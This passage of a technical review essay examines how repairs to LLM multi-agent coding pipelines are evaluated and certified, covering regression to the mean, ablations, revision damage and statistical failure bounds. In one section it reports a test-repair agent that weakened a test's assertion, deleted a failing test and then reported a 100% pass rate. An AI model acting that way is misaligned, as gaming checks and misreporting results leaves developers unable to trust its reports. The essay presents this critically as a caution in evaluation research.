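Lyu and colleagues built one repair and added it to all three coding pipelines. It mainly targets the handover from the planner to the coder, but it also changes the wording the planner receives.

### How the repair works

For each request, the repaired pipeline goes through these steps:

1. The pipeline's own model writes two rewordings of the request, using the same four operators as the search.
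2. The pipeline spreads its ten attempts over the three wordings, so each wording gets three or four.
3. In each attempt, the planner writes a plan as before.
4. A new agent, the monitor, expands the plan. Its prompt follows the five error patterns from the failure analysis. The monitor explains core concepts and phrases about quantity, splits complicated steps into smaller ones, and works through three edge cases.
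5. The coder writes a program from the expanded plan.
6. The monitor reads the program and checks it against the expanded plan. If they don't match, the coder revises the program. The monitor does this only once and doesn't run the code.

The monitor added examples and the missing logic to the plan that didn't explain what to do with an empty substring, and the coder then wrote a correct program.

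The monitor reads the planner's list of requirements as well as its logic steps, so it can restore details that the steps leave out. Giving the coder the user's request or asking the planner for a more detailed plan might do the same with fewer calls. Lyu and colleagues prefer a separate agent because developers can add it to an existing pipeline without changing the other agents, but they didn't compare it with these simpler options.

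### How many failures it fixed

The repaired pipelines solved between 40.0% and 88.9% of the failures that the search had found, but both extremes come from small groups. The lowest rate is 8 of 20, for PairCoder with DeepSeek-Coder-V2 on CodeContest, and the highest is 8 of 9, for MetaGPT with the same model on CoderEval. Their 95% confidence intervals are about 19% to 64% and 52% to almost 100%, so the true rates could be fairly close.

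Added up over all 36 combinations, the repair solved 512 of 860 failures, or about 60%. The table combines the four sets of problems.

| Pipeline | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Collaboration | 96 of 122 (79%) | 50 of 104 (48%) | 64 of 118 (54%) |
| MetaGPT | 73 of 106 (69%) | 47 of 90 (52%) | 59 of 92 (64%) |
| PairCoder | 41 of 81 (51%) | 44 of 75 (59%) | 38 of 72 (53%) |

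Lyu and colleagues conclude that weaker models benefit more, because they have more trouble understanding plans. The first two rows fit this, but PairCoder had its highest rate with GPT-4o. Chance could also explain the first two rows, since more of a weaker model's recorded failures are probably chance failures, which can disappear without any repair.

For Self-Collaboration with GPT-3.5, the repair solved 83.9% of the failures classed as planner-coder gaps, 57.1% of those with wrong plans, and none of those with ambiguous requests. The first two percentages would match 26 of 31 failures and 4 of 7, and with so few failures the difference between them is uncertain.

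### What the unrepaired pipeline would have solved

Lyu and colleagues give the unrepaired pipelines a success rate of zero on these problems because the pipelines had failed on all of them. But that rate comes from the same ten runs used to select each problem. If the unrepaired pipeline ran ten more times on the same wordings, it would probably solve some of the problems.

The table shows how many failed wordings would pass at least once in ten runs, as in pass@10, if every failed wording had the same chance of passing a single run.

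| Chance of passing a single run | Failures solved in ten fresh attempts, without a repair |
|---|---|
| 1% | 10% |
| 3% | 26% |
| 5% | 40% |
| 10% | 65% |
| 20% | 89% |

A pass rate of 5% would be enough to match the lowest published repair rate, and about 9% would match the average repair rate of 60%. This effect is regression to the mean, in which cases chosen for an extreme result tend to look less extreme when measured again.

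The study doesn't show what the pass rates were. As a rough guide, if all pass rates from 0 to 1 were equally common among the mutants, 48% of those that failed all of their first ten runs would pass at least one of the next ten. The real share would be lower if many of the failed mutants never pass, and higher if many belong to problems that the pipeline solves only occasionally. The share seems unlikely to be zero, and it could be large enough to explain much of the reported repair.

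A control that reran the unrepaired pipelines ten times on each of the 860 failures would settle this. It would take 8,600 runs, which is less than the query budget for one of the 36 searches if each query is one run. If the control solved 25% of the failures, the repair would account for about 35 of the 60 percentage points, which would still be a good result.

For a fair comparison, the control should also get as much time as the repaired pipeline. On HumanEval with GPT-3.5, the repair increased the average time per attempt by roughly a quarter, from 10.9 to 13.6 seconds for Self-Collaboration, from 14.8 to 18.4 for MetaGPT and from 16.4 to 20.1 for PairCoder. The unrepaired pipeline could therefore make about twelve attempts in the time the repaired one needs for ten.

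### Whether the repair saw its test problems

Lyu and colleagues state that they used half of each dataset for testing and the other half for repair. The published numbers don't seem to match this description. For MetaGPT with GPT-3.5 on HumanEval, the share of solved problems fell from 0.7073 to 0.4085 during the search. Over all 164 problems, that is a fall from 116 to 67, and the difference of 49 is exactly the number of failures listed in the repair results. Half of HumanEval would be 82 problems, and no whole number out of 82 gives 0.4085.

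In 28 of the 36 combinations, the number of failures in the repair results equals the number of problems lost in the search, and in the rest the two differ by at most three. The split may refer to something else, such as the problems used to write the monitor's prompt, or the tables may combine results from both halves.

The researchers based the monitor's prompt on patterns they found by reading a sample of the failures, and a repair tends to look better on the failures that inspired it than on new ones. The prompt is quite general, so the advantage may be small, but testing on problems that nobody had looked at would give a cleaner result.

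### Which parts of the repair help

Using GPT-3.5, Lyu and colleagues removed the parts of the repair method one at a time. Removing any part lowered the repair rate in all three pipelines, though the code check mattered least. MetaGPT benefited more from the expanded plan than from the extra wordings, which they attribute to its abstract plans. PairCoder, whose plans are easier to read, benefited more from the extra wordings.

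They also tested each part of the repair separately. The code check alone achieved about 40% of the full repair's effect, which they take as evidence that it catches real mismatches. But they did not include an unrepaired pipeline in this comparison. With GPT-3.5, the full repair solved 68% of the failures, so 40% of its effect is about 27%. An unrepaired pipeline that passes just over 3% of the time per run would also solve about 27% of the failures if given ten fresh attempts at each. The code check may therefore have contributed a lot or nothing.

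The comparisons between versions are more reliable than any single rate, because every version gets the same benefit from chance. If the full repair solves clearly more failures than the version without expanded plans, the expanded plans probably help.

### Why three wordings suit pass@10

Spreading attempts over several wordings can raise pass@10 without making a typical program any more likely to be correct.

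Suppose the earlier pipeline, which always fails on 5% of the wordings of each problem, always succeeds on the others. Without the repair, a user with a bad wording gets ten wrong programs. With the repair, three or four of the ten come from that wording, and the rest usually come from good ones. But a user whose own wording is fine will sometimes get wrong programs from a bad rewording. If the rewordings are as likely to be bad as the wordings users choose, 5% of all programs are wrong with or without the repair.

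The pass@10 score improves greatly because all ten attempts now fail only if all three wordings are bad, which has a probability of 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. To benefit, a developer needs a way to pick a correct program from the ten.

One way would be to run the three programs, one from each wording, on the same inputs and keep the behaviour that at least two of them share. In this example, that would reduce the share of users who get a wrong program from 5% to about 0.7%. The developer wouldn't need a reference answer, though three programs take about three times as long as one.

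The repair may also work better than the example suggests. Lyu and colleagues observed that rewording sometimes clarifies an ambiguous phrase. The monitor might also improve every attempt. Comparing the number of passing programs out of ten before and after the repair would show whether it does, but the published repair rates only count how many problems were solved.

### Searching again after the repair

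The study's other test avoids the problem of selected failures. Lyu and colleagues reran the whole search on the repaired pipelines and compared the number of failures with the number from the first search. This tested both versions on new mutants, so an unlucky set of earlier runs couldn't make the repair look good.

The search found fewer failures in all three repaired pipelines. The reduction ranged from 31.2% to 85.7% on HumanEval, and from 28.6% to 53.8% for Self-Collaboration across models and datasets. These reductions are much better evidence than the repair rates, and they suggest that the repaired pipelines are harder to break with this kind of search.

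The size of the improvement is less certain. The largest reduction was for PairCoder with GPT-4o on HumanEval, where failures fell from 14 to 2. If the two counts are independent, the 95% confidence interval for this reduction is about 38% to 98%. This reduction is also the best result among many combinations, so it is probably partly due to luck. Searching the unrepaired pipeline a second time would show how much the count varies without a repair. If the second search found 9 failures instead of 14, a fall to 9 after a repair would be little evidence that the repair helped.

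The definition of a failure also favours the repair. The search still records a failure only when all ten attempts fail, but those attempts now cover three wordings. In the example above, the repaired pipeline would almost never fail all ten, although 5% of its programs would still be wrong.

The repair also uses the same four operators as the test, so the mutants in the second search are the kind of text that the repaired pipeline generates for itself. The pipeline might perform less well on typos, unfinished sentences or a pasted error message. Testing it with operators not used in the repair would show how far the improvement carries over to other inputs.

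### Repairs tested on complete sets of tasks

Cemri and colleagues, who developed the MAST taxonomy of failures, tested their changes on complete sets of tasks rather than only on tasks that had failed earlier. Any tasks that a change broke would therefore reduce its measured gain.

Their first system was MathChat, from the agent framework AG2. Its two agents solve maths problems using Python. One change gave the agents a clearer prompt with a section on checking the answer. The other replaced the two agents with three: one to solve the problem, one to write code, and one to review the discussion and decide when to stop. Each version attempted the same 200 problems six times.

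| Version of MathChat | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.75% | 84.25% |
| Clearer prompt | 89.75% | 89.00% |
| Three agents | 85.50% | 88.83% |

The clearer prompt helped with both models. The new three-agent structure helped with GPT-4o, but its gain with GPT-4 was within ordinary variation (p = 0.4). With six repetitions, run-to-run randomness is unlikely to explain the larger gains. A developer who tested the three-agent structure on only one model could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

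The second system was ChatDev, the simulated software company. One change let only senior agents end a conversation and told the reviewers to look for edge cases specific to the task. The other turned the one-way process into a loop, which ends when the agent acting as chief technology officer confirms that the program addresses every review or when the loop reaches a limit.

ChatDev solved 8 of 32 programming tasks (25.0%) before the changes, 11 (34.4%) with the new prompts and 13 (40.6%) with the loop. If the results were independent, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between 8 and 13 about 29% of the time. On HumanEval, the score rose from 89.6% to 90.3% with the new prompts and 91.5% with the loop, gains of about one and three problems. Cemri and colleagues don't consider these improvements substantial, and argue that reliable systems need deeper changes.

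An automated search for better designs gave similarly mixed results. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) describes a program that repeatedly redesigned a multi-agent system using MAST. The original design succeeded on 40% of the programming tasks. A version with better context handling reached 47%, and one with new verification and communication steps reached 53%. When the search could also change the number and types of agents, it removed the verification step, and success fell to 30%. This is some evidence that verification matters, although the last version also differed in other ways.

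### When checking and repairing makes things worse

A step that checks and revises programs can break correct ones. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens when a model repeatedly revises its own answers.

Let α be the probability that a revision fixes a wrong answer, and β the probability that it breaks a correct one. If the share of correct answers is Q and the model revises all of them, the new share is

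$$Q' = Q(1-\beta) + (1-Q)\alpha$$

Revision raises the share only while Q is below α/(α + β).

In ordinary conditions, a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, fixed 42% of wrong answers to school maths problems (α = 0.42) and broke 2% of correct ones (β = 0.02). The break-even point was about 95%, and five rounds of revision raised the share of correct answers from 74.0% to 87.5%. The researchers then gave the reviser a copy of the problem with a changed number or condition, while the checker still saw the original. The model now fixed 32% of wrong answers but broke 79% of correct ones. After five rounds, the share of correct answers had fallen from 70.0% to 11.6%.

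In one of these problems, a customer pays for every 10 minutes of a 150-minute period, and the model correctly answered 75 dollars. The reviser's copy of the problem had 17 minutes instead of 10, so the reviser changed the answer to 40 dollars. The checker had given the correct answer four of eight votes, and it gave the wrong one six.

Few developers would give a reviser a deliberately altered request, so the collapse is not evidence of how ordinary pipelines will perform. But something similar can happen when a plan omits or distorts a detail. Lyu and colleagues' monitor checks the program against the expanded plan. If the plan is wrong but the coder wrote a correct program anyway, the monitor may send the program back for a revision that breaks it. Limiting the check to one round reduces the risk.

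Testing a repair only on earlier failures can't reveal this damage, because the test includes no correct answers for the repair to break. Q is then 0, and the formula reduces to Q′ = α. In such a test, the harmful loop would fix 32% of the failures, even though it breaks most answers that start out correct.

In a related experiment, Wu and colleagues introduced the altered problems only in the third round. The share of correct answers rose to 87% by the second round, then fell to 12% by the sixth. In a control where the model answered from scratch each time instead of revising, the share stayed between 47% and 85%, so random variation between answers doesn't explain the drop.

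They propose two ways to limit the damage. The first estimates the probability that the current answer is correct and stops when another revision would do more harm than good. It ended at 72.2% with the altered problems, compared with 70.0% for no revision, a difference that could be due to chance. The second keeps the old answer unless the new one gets at least five more of the eight votes. It ended at 74.2% with the altered problems. In ordinary conditions it ended at 81.0%, compared with 87.5% after five rounds of unconditional revision, so protecting against bad revisions also blocks some good ones.

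### Choosing a repair with a different model

Developers often have to choose among several possible repairs. Testing each one on the deployed agent takes time, so they may instead use a stronger model, or a model that reads the log of the failed run, to pick the most promising one. In *Repairs for Whom?*, Liao and Liang (2026) measured how much developers lose by choosing this way.

Liao and Liang took failed runs and listed alternative actions at several steps. Like Canale and Soulis, they scored each alternative by how much more often the agent succeeded after taking it than after taking the original action. The 40.0% to 88.9% figures lack this control. Liao and Liang also used separate runs to choose a repair and to measure its value.

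When the agent, based on Qwen2.5-7B, chose repairs using its own test runs in a simulated household, those repairs raised its success rate by about 0.71 more than random ones did. When the larger Qwen2.5-14B did the test runs instead, the chosen repairs raised the smaller agent's success rate by 0.25 less. Twenty test runs of each candidate repair by the larger model led to no better choices than two by the agent itself. In a simulated web shop, using the larger model's test runs reduced the gain by only 0.07, but the choice of repair also mattered much less there.

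A stronger model can be a poor judge of repairs for a weaker agent because it may succeed without them. In one failed run, the best repair for the smaller agent was to go to the fridge at the start. The larger model already succeeded from that point without help, so the repair seemed worthless, and the model ranked going to the fridge at step 20 higher.

The problem can also arise after an update. Liao and Liang fine-tuned the agent on repairs that had worked and let the new version choose repairs for the old one. Those choices were 0.55 to 0.60 worse than the old agent's own.

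These experiments changed single actions of single agents, while a monitor is a permanent part of a pipeline. Still, they are a good reason to test a repair on the model that will run it and to retest it when that model changes. Lyu and colleagues did the first of these, running the monitor on the pipeline's own model and testing each combination separately.

### Repairs that change the test

A repair can also raise the pass rate by making the tests easier. Lee (2026), in *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair*, studied a five-agent pipeline that writes user interface tests for a large business application and rewrites those that fail.

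In one case, a test required a value to be exactly 5. After several failed attempts, the agent changed the test to accept any value that wasn't empty or zero. In another, the agent couldn't get a navigation test to pass, so it deleted the test. The final report gave a 100% pass rate for the remaining tests.

The pipeline eventually got all tests to pass in seven of ten groups of scenarios, but in only one on the first attempt. The first figure is hard to interpret because the agents could change what counted as a pass. Lee documents individual cases of weakened and deleted tests but doesn't estimate how common they are.

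This pipeline's job was to edit tests, whereas a coding pipeline is supposed to change the program. But many coding pipelines also write their own tests, and a loop that runs until those tests pass can succeed by changing either the program or the tests. Lyu and colleagues used benchmark tests that the pipeline could not control, so changes to the tests cannot explain their results. A developer without such tests can freeze the pipeline's tests before the repair starts, require a person to approve any change to them, and report how many tests ran as well as the share that passed.

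## What evidence would certify a repaired pipeline

Before deploying a repaired pipeline, a developer wants to know how often it will fail on untested requests. A certificate gives an upper bound on the failure rate of one fixed version of the pipeline, for a named distribution of inputs and at a stated confidence level.

### What a certificate has to name

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Pipeline version | Release 2.3, with its prompts, tools, temperature and a dated version of the model |
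| Input distribution | Coding requests picked at random from last month's users |
| Operators | One rewording of each request, by an LLM or by added typos |
| Failure rule | A single run whose program fails the tests for that request |
| Bound | At most 5% of the reworded requests fail |
| Confidence | 95% |

The confidence level describes the method, not the individual pipeline. A pipeline whose true failure rate is above the bound gets a certificate at most 5% of the time. If a company tests 100 such pipelines and no good ones, about five could pass, and all five certificates would be wrong.

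Real certification schemes sometimes leave out the most important items. Böhme describes a security certification scheme for medical devices that used a fuzzer to look for vulnerabilities. The scheme didn't specify how much fuzzing was enough or how much remaining risk was acceptable, so testers decided when to stop mostly from experience.

The bound also has to be an absolute failure rate, because results can be consistent even when every run fails. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Winners, Different Success Rates*, restarted agents from 12 points where a task had gone wrong and compared three recovery options: retrying, verifying the work so far, and replacing the agent. With one run of each option per batch, two separate batches agreed on the best option 85.4% of the time for the model GPT-5.6 Luna, but the chosen options succeeded in only 1.4% of fresh runs. In every case where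 the batches agreed, all three options had failed in both. A rewording test that only compares outputs can likewise pass a pipeline that fails consistently.

### What each kind of evidence supports

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Old failures now pass | The repair may have fixed these wordings | Whether chance explains the passes, and what happens on other wordings |
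| A new search with the same budget finds fewer failures | The pipeline is harder to break with this search | Other operators, and how often users would meet a failure |
| Unseen tasks and unseen operators pass | The improvement carries over to new inputs | The failure rate in use |
| A random sample contains few failures | An upper bound on the failure rate for that distribution | Very rare failures, and other distributions |
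| Inputs that worked before still work | The repair did little damage | Whether the failure rate was acceptable in the first place |

The evidence gets stronger with each row of the table, down to the random sample. The last row is evidence on a different question, so a developer needs it as well as the sample. Lyu and colleagues retested old failures and repeated their search, so their evidence reaches the second row.

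Even a retest of old failures is useful only if the test could have failed. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, give the example of an agent that has to fix how a program formats dates for different countries. The agent writes a test that checks whether the output is text. The test passes, but it would also have passed before the fix.

To measure how common this is, Xu and Wu recorded the checks that a repair agent ran while working on 110 software bugs, then reran each check on the original faulty code and on the developers' own fix. Of 2,548 comparable passing checks, 46.0% also passed on the faulty code, so they could not show whether the bug was fixed. In 23.8% of ordinary runs, these were the only passing checks the agent had when it submitted its work.

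Some checks, by contrast, tested details of the agent's solution and so rejected a correct alternative. Of the checks that failed on the faulty code and passed on the agent's version, 26.9% also failed on the developers' fix.

When a repaired pipeline passes a retest that the unrepaired version also passes, the result is no evidence that the repair helped. It can still count towards a bound on the repaired pipeline's failure rate, because that rate doesn't depend on why the pipeline passes.

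Telling the agent whether its check had also passed on the faulty code improved its evidence. With this feedback, 13.6% of runs ended without a relevant passing check, compared with 21.4% when the agent got a general reminder. But the share of bugs it fixed hardly changed (66.8% and 66.0%), so a repair still has to be tested independently afterwards, even if the agent's checks improve.

### How many tests a bound needs

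Suppose a pipeline fails on a fraction p of requests. The probability that N independent tests all pass is

$$(1-p)^N$$

Setting the probability of N passes in a row, (1 − p)^N, to 5% and solving for the failure rate p gives an upper bound of about 3/N. So 300 tests without a failure support the claim, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is at most 1%.

A plan that allows no failures often rejects good pipelines. A pipeline with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would complete 300 tests without a failure only 22% of the time. The tester can allow some failures by running more tests, but must fix the number allowed in advance. The table shows how many tests the exact binomial calculation requires.

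| Failures allowed | Tests for a 5% bound | Tests for a 1% bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 3 | 153 | 773 |
| 5 | 208 | 1,049 |
| 10 | 336 | 1,693 |

Invalid rewordings make a plan that allows no failures even harder to pass. If 0.8% of the rewordings change the meaning and 90% of those fail the original tests, a perfect pipeline would pass all 300 tests only 11% of the time. People who don't know the results therefore have to check the rewordings before the failures are counted.

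These numbers assume that the tests are independent. Suppose a tester takes 100 tasks and words each one in ten ways. A pipeline that fails on one wording of a hard task will often fail on the others, so the ten results partly repeat each other. Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

$$1 + (m-1)\,r$$

Here m is the number of wordings per task and r is the correlation between the results of two wordings of the same task. With m = 10 and r = 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, and the 1,000 tests provide about as much information as 182 independent tests. If none fails, the bound is roughly 1.6% instead of 0.3%.

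If no test fails, the tester can't estimate r from the results and has to take it from earlier data. The cautious choice is to assume r = 1 and count only the 100 tasks, which gives an upper bound of 3% on the failure rate. Using 1,000 different tasks with one wording each avoids the problem, but each new task needs its own oracle.

To estimate a failure rate instead of bounding it from above, a tester can use Hoeffding's inequality. It limits how far the observed rate $\hat{p}$ is likely to be from the true rate:

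$$P\left(|\hat{p}-p| \ge \varepsilon\right) \le 2e^{-2N\varepsilon^2}$$

Hoeffding's inequality requires 738 runs to estimate the failure rate within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence, and 18,445 to estimate it within 1 point. Because the inequality holds for any failure rate, it requires many more runs than necessary when failures are rare. If no run fails, the one-sided version needs 14,979 runs to show at 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1%, while the exact binomial calculation needs 299.

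Comparing two repairs can also take many runs. Xu and colleagues, in the study of recovery options, used a rule based on Hoeffding's inequality to certify which of several options is best. They tested it on simulated data with known success rates. When the best option led by 40 percentage points, the rule certified it 97.9% of the time with 128 runs per option. When the lead was 6 points, the rule certified it less than 0.1% of the time, even with 512 runs per option.

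The formula explains the second result. With three options at 95% confidence, the rule requires an observed lead of about 27 points after 128 runs and 14 points after 512. The required lead would fall to 6 points after about 2,660 runs per option. A less cautious statistical test would need fewer runs. With success rates around 80%, an ordinary comparison of two options has an 80% chance of detecting a 6-point difference with about 700 runs of each.

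A developer may not need to settle such a small difference. If two repairs seem to meet the bound, the developer only needs to pick one and certify it.

### Estimating failures that nobody has seen

A failure rate doesn't show how many kinds of failure the tests have missed. Ecologists have a similar problem when they catch insects in a rainforest and want to know how many species they haven't caught. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies their methods to software testing, treating test inputs as the insects and kinds of program behaviour as the species.

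The main tool is the Good-Turing estimate. If $f_1$ kinds of behaviour have appeared exactly once in n tests, the probability that the next test shows a new kind is about

$$\frac{f_1}{n}$$

The reason is that if we remove one test at random, the chance that no other test showed the same kind of behaviour is exactly $f_1/n$. The next test is a nearly identical case, because it is also compared with a set of tests that doesn't include it.

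Suppose a tester runs 500 random requests and 13 fail. The tester reads the failures and finds seven causes: one explains five failures, two explain two each, and four explain one each. The probability that the next request fails for a new reason is about 4/500, or 0.8%. If the developer fixed all seven causes completely and broke nothing, the failure rate should fall from 2.6% to about 0.8%. Because only four causes were seen once, that estimate could easily be off by a factor of two.

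A related formula, the Chao1 estimator, gives the number of kinds still to be found as roughly $f_1^2/(2f_2)$, where $f_2$ is the number of kinds seen exactly twice. In the example, that is 16/4, or four more causes.

Böhme shows the method on a week of fuzzing an image-processing library. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths through the program had appeared only once, so the estimated chance that the next input would find a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, 95 paths had appeared only once, and the chance was down to about 8 in 10 million. The fuzzer had found no crashes. An undiscovered crash would count as a new kind of behaviour, so the estimate is also an upper limit on the chance that the next input causes one.

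Testing an agent pipeline requires a coarser definition of a kind of behaviour. If every distinct plan counted as a new kind, almost every kind would appear only once and the estimate would stay close to 100%. *AgentAssay*, Bhardwaj's testing framework, instead defines a kind by the sequence of actions and tools.

The estimate also assumes that every test comes from the same distribution. Guided search breaks this assumption because it uses earlier results to choose the next input. For example, when a search keeps rewording a request that failed, a cause that would have appeared once can appear several times. This lowers $f_1$, so the estimate understates the remaining risk.

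The search can also reach new behaviour suddenly. In Böhme's example, the fuzzer had covered 70.5% of the program's statements after ten minutes. A related formula predicted that coverage would reach 71.7% after 15 minutes, but it reached 83.3%. In tests on six programs, Böhme found that the estimates still became more accurate as the number of inputs grew. However, those campaigns used many millions of inputs, far more than a search with 1,000 mutants.

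Even an accurate estimate covers only the inputs the fuzzer can generate from its seeds and operators, so an estimate for users' requests still has to come from a random sample of those requests.

### Showing that the repair did no harm

A repair can break requests that used to work, so a developer also needs to compare the two versions on ordinary inputs. Finding no significant difference isn't enough, because a small test rarely finds one. Suppose both versions attempt the same 100 tasks, and the repaired one fails three that the original passed and passes three that the original failed. Their measured success rates are equal, but the repaired version's true rate could still be up to 4 percentage points lower.

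A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. The developer first chooses a margin, the largest loss that would be acceptable. The test then assumes that the repaired version is worse by at least that margin, and the developer has to collect enough evidence to reject this assumption. If b tasks went from pass to fail and c went from fail to pass among N tasks, the upper limit on the loss at 95% confidence is approximately

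$$\frac{b-c}{N} + 1.645\,\frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{N}$$

With 1,000 tasks, 30 losses and 28 gains, the limit is about 1.5 percentage points. The repaired version would pass with a margin of 2 points but not 1.

AgentAssay does something similar when it compares a new version of an agent with an old one. It reports a failure if the drop in pass rate is statistically significant and at least as large as a chosen threshold. It reports a pass only if there was no significant drop and the test had enough runs to detect a drop of that size. Otherwise the verdict is "inconclusive".

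Bhardwaj's framework uses the same three verdicts for a single version. If an agent has to pass at least 85% of its runs and passes 45 of 50, the verdict is inconclusive, because the true rate could be as low as 79%. If it passes 180 of 200, which is also 90%, the lower limit on the true rate is just above 85% and the agent passes. A developer who sees "inconclusive" knows to run more tests, whereas an ordinary pass or fail would not show that the first 50 runs were too few to decide.

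AgentAssay can also stop a test early, using the sequential probability ratio test. Suppose a good agent passes 90% of its runs and an unacceptable one passes 80%. The test keeps a running total that tracks which of these two rates fits the results better. Each passed run lowers the total by 0.118 and each failed run raises it by 0.693, so one failure cancels out about six passes. The agent passes the test if the total falls to −2.25 and fails if it rises to 2.89. Passing the first 20 runs is therefore enough to pass the test, and failing the first five is enough to fail it.

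The limits keep the chance of rejecting the good agent to about 5% and the chance of accepting the bad one to about 10%, even though the tester checks the total after every run. With an ordinary test, checking after every run and stopping at the first good result would produce many more false passes.

Bhardwaj reports that the method needs an average of 52 runs for the good agent and 34 for the bad one, compared with 109 for a fixed-length test. The paper's formulas instead give about 54 for both agents and 189 for the fixed-length test, although a standard test of these two hypotheses needs only about 100. So the method saves about half the runs in this example.

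Passing the test rules out the unacceptable agent, but it doesn't show that the pass rate is at least 90%. After 20 straight passes, the failure rate could still be as high as 14%.

The experiments don't yet show that AgentAssay can detect a worse agent. Every agent passed every run, so the pass rate never dropped, and the experiments with deliberately damaged agents were still in preparation. The framework also checks for changes in behaviour, such as in the number of tokens or the order of steps, and it often found them when the pass rate stayed the same. These changes could give an early warning, but they aren't necessarily failures.

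### When the same tests are used twice

A bound on the failure rate is valid only if the test inputs were not used to build or choose the pipeline. Suppose a developer tries 20 repairs on the same 300 requests and keeps any that has no failures. If every repair fails on 1% of requests and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 63%. The developer would then claim that the failure rate is below 1%, although none of the repairs meets that limit.

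The developer can avoid this by choosing a repair on one set of requests and certifying it on another, which takes 299 fresh tests. Alternatively, the developer can divide the 5% error by 20, which raises the number of tests per repair from 299 to 597.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?*, show both precautions in a two-agent system where a helper writes a message for a receiver, which then answers a question. Waiting for the message takes time, so the system skips it when the receiver is already confident. Under the certificate, skipping changes at most 5% of the affected answers.

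Li and colleagues considered 20 confidence thresholds and tested each at an error level of 0.1%, so that the total chance of certifying a bad threshold was at most 2%. At this level, even a threshold with no changed answers needs at least 135 skipped questions to pass, compared with 59 at the usual 5% level. If no threshold passes, the system always waits for the message. They also used separate sets of questions to choose the thresholds and to test them.

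In three cases, though, they had already used the test questions to choose how to measure the receiver's confidence. They call these certificates "nominal" because the stated error level no longer applies. They therefore relied on fresh questions, where skipping changed 12 of 595, 13 of 595 and 16 of 558 answers. All three results kept the upper limit below 5%. They needed the fresh questions to show that the reuse had done no visible harm in these cases.

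The effect of skipping messages also varied by subject. On one benchmark in the study, skipping changed 37 of 1,069 answers (3.5%) overall, but 12 of 72 (17%) among engineering questions. When Li and colleagues certified each subject separately, the system could skip only 11.1% of messages instead of 40.5%. A developer who needs a guarantee for each type of request therefore needs a separate sample of each.

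The certificate also does not establish that the receiver's answer is correct, since it only compares that answer with the one the receiver would have given after reading the message. In some certified cases, the message made the receiver less accurate.

### Proofs that cover every word substitution

Testing a sample of rewordings can miss a rare one that fails. For some text classifiers, such as those that label film reviews as positive or negative, researchers can rule out such failures with a proof. The tester lists the allowed substitutes for each word, and the proof shows that no combination of them changes the label.

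A sentence of 20 words with five substitutes for each has 6²⁰ versions, or about 3.7 quadrillion, which is too many to run. One method calculates, layer by layer, a range that must contain each number inside the network, whichever substitutes are used. If the lowest possible score of the chosen label is still above the highest possible score of every other label, no combination of these substitutes can change the label. Another method classifies many randomly substituted versions of the sentence and takes a majority vote. Its guarantee covers the vote rather than the original classifier, and has a small stated chance of error.

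Such a proof is stronger than a sampled bound because it holds even if an attacker chooses the words. But it shows only that the label stays the same, not that the label is correct. It also covers only the listed substitutions and doesn't establish that the listed words are equivalent, such as "great" and "superb".

Free paraphrase doesn't fit this approach because it changes the order and number of words, and there is no finite list of allowed versions. The calculated ranges also widen with each layer, and in a large model they soon become too wide to be useful. In a pipeline, a single different token in a planner's output can also change every later step, including which tools the agent calls.

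A developer can build a small, exact guarantee into the pipeline. If a fixed program removes double spaces and standardises quotation marks before the planner reads the request, all versions that differ only in these ways become identical. The pipeline then can't respond to those differences, although its results will still vary from run to run.

### Whether a certificate needs a specification

Some researchers doubt that tests can ever support a claim about untested inputs. Böhme's roadmap quotes John Rushby's 1992 argument that an engineer can test a bridge at a few critical points because a slightly heavier load has a slightly larger effect. Software has no such continuity, so a program can work on one input and fail on another that looks almost the same, as with the reworded Fibonacci request.

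A missing specification seems to make the problem worse. Without an exact rule for which requests mean the same thing, nobody can define the set of inputs on which the pipeline should behave the same. A claim about "all rewordings" then has no clear meaning, and testing can't prove it.

Böhme answers that statistical estimates don't require continuity. A random sample of 300 requests supports a bound on the failure rate even if success and failure alternate without pattern. The sample only has to come from the same distribution as the requests the claim covers. It can easily miss a failure that occurs once in a million requests, but such a failure adds little to the rate.

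The missing specification matters less than it seems for a claim of this kind. If the developer samples requests exactly as users wrote them, someone has to judge whether each output is right for its request, but not whether two requests mean the same thing. Equivalence matters when the tester rewords a request and wants to reuse the original's tests, and people can then check a few hundred pairs by hand.

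The developer still needs an oracle to decide whether each test failed. If the oracle catches only 80% of failures, 300 tests without a recorded failure support a bound of 1.25% instead of 1%. The developer also needs to decide in advance how to judge requests with two reasonable readings, such as by accepting either reading or requiring the pipeline to ask the user which one they meant.

A certificate on a stated distribution is possible without a formal specification, but whether it is enough depends on how much harm a failure would do. A 1% failure rate may be fine for a coding assistant whose user reads and tests every program, but an agent that makes 100,000 payments a day would get about 1,000 wrong at that rate. Attackers are also a problem because they don't choose their requests at random. For an agent that can do serious damage, a developer also needs limits that don't depend on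 the model, such as a maximum payment or human approval for deletions.

### What voids a certificate

A certificate stops applying when the pipeline changes, including when the developer changes a prompt, a tool, the temperature or the number of attempts, or makes a repair after the test. Changes the developer doesn't make also count. Bhardwaj describes a support agent that sends 93% of tickets to the right department on Monday and 71% on Wednesday, because the provider has updated the model without notice. A developer can reduce this risk by using a dated version of the model, if the provider offers one.

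Evidence about an old version can't simply be carried over to a new one. To save time, AgentAssay can start a test with the results of earlier runs. With the limits in the example above, 20 earlier passes would put the running total at −2.36, so the new version would pass without a single run. Bhardwaj notes that the method keeps its error rates only if the two versions have similar pass rates, but the test is supposed to find out whether they do.

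Changes in the inputs matter as well. Users may start to ask for different things, write in another language or paste longer documents. An agent with memory also changes as its records grow, even if its code stays the same. Li and colleagues advise operators to repeat the certification on their own requests, because the certificates assume that future questions resemble the test questions.

The failure rule also has to stay the same. In one of their tests, skipping the message changed 1.1% of answers when their own program extracted the answers from the text. When another program extracted them from the same text, 5.2% changed, which is above the limit.

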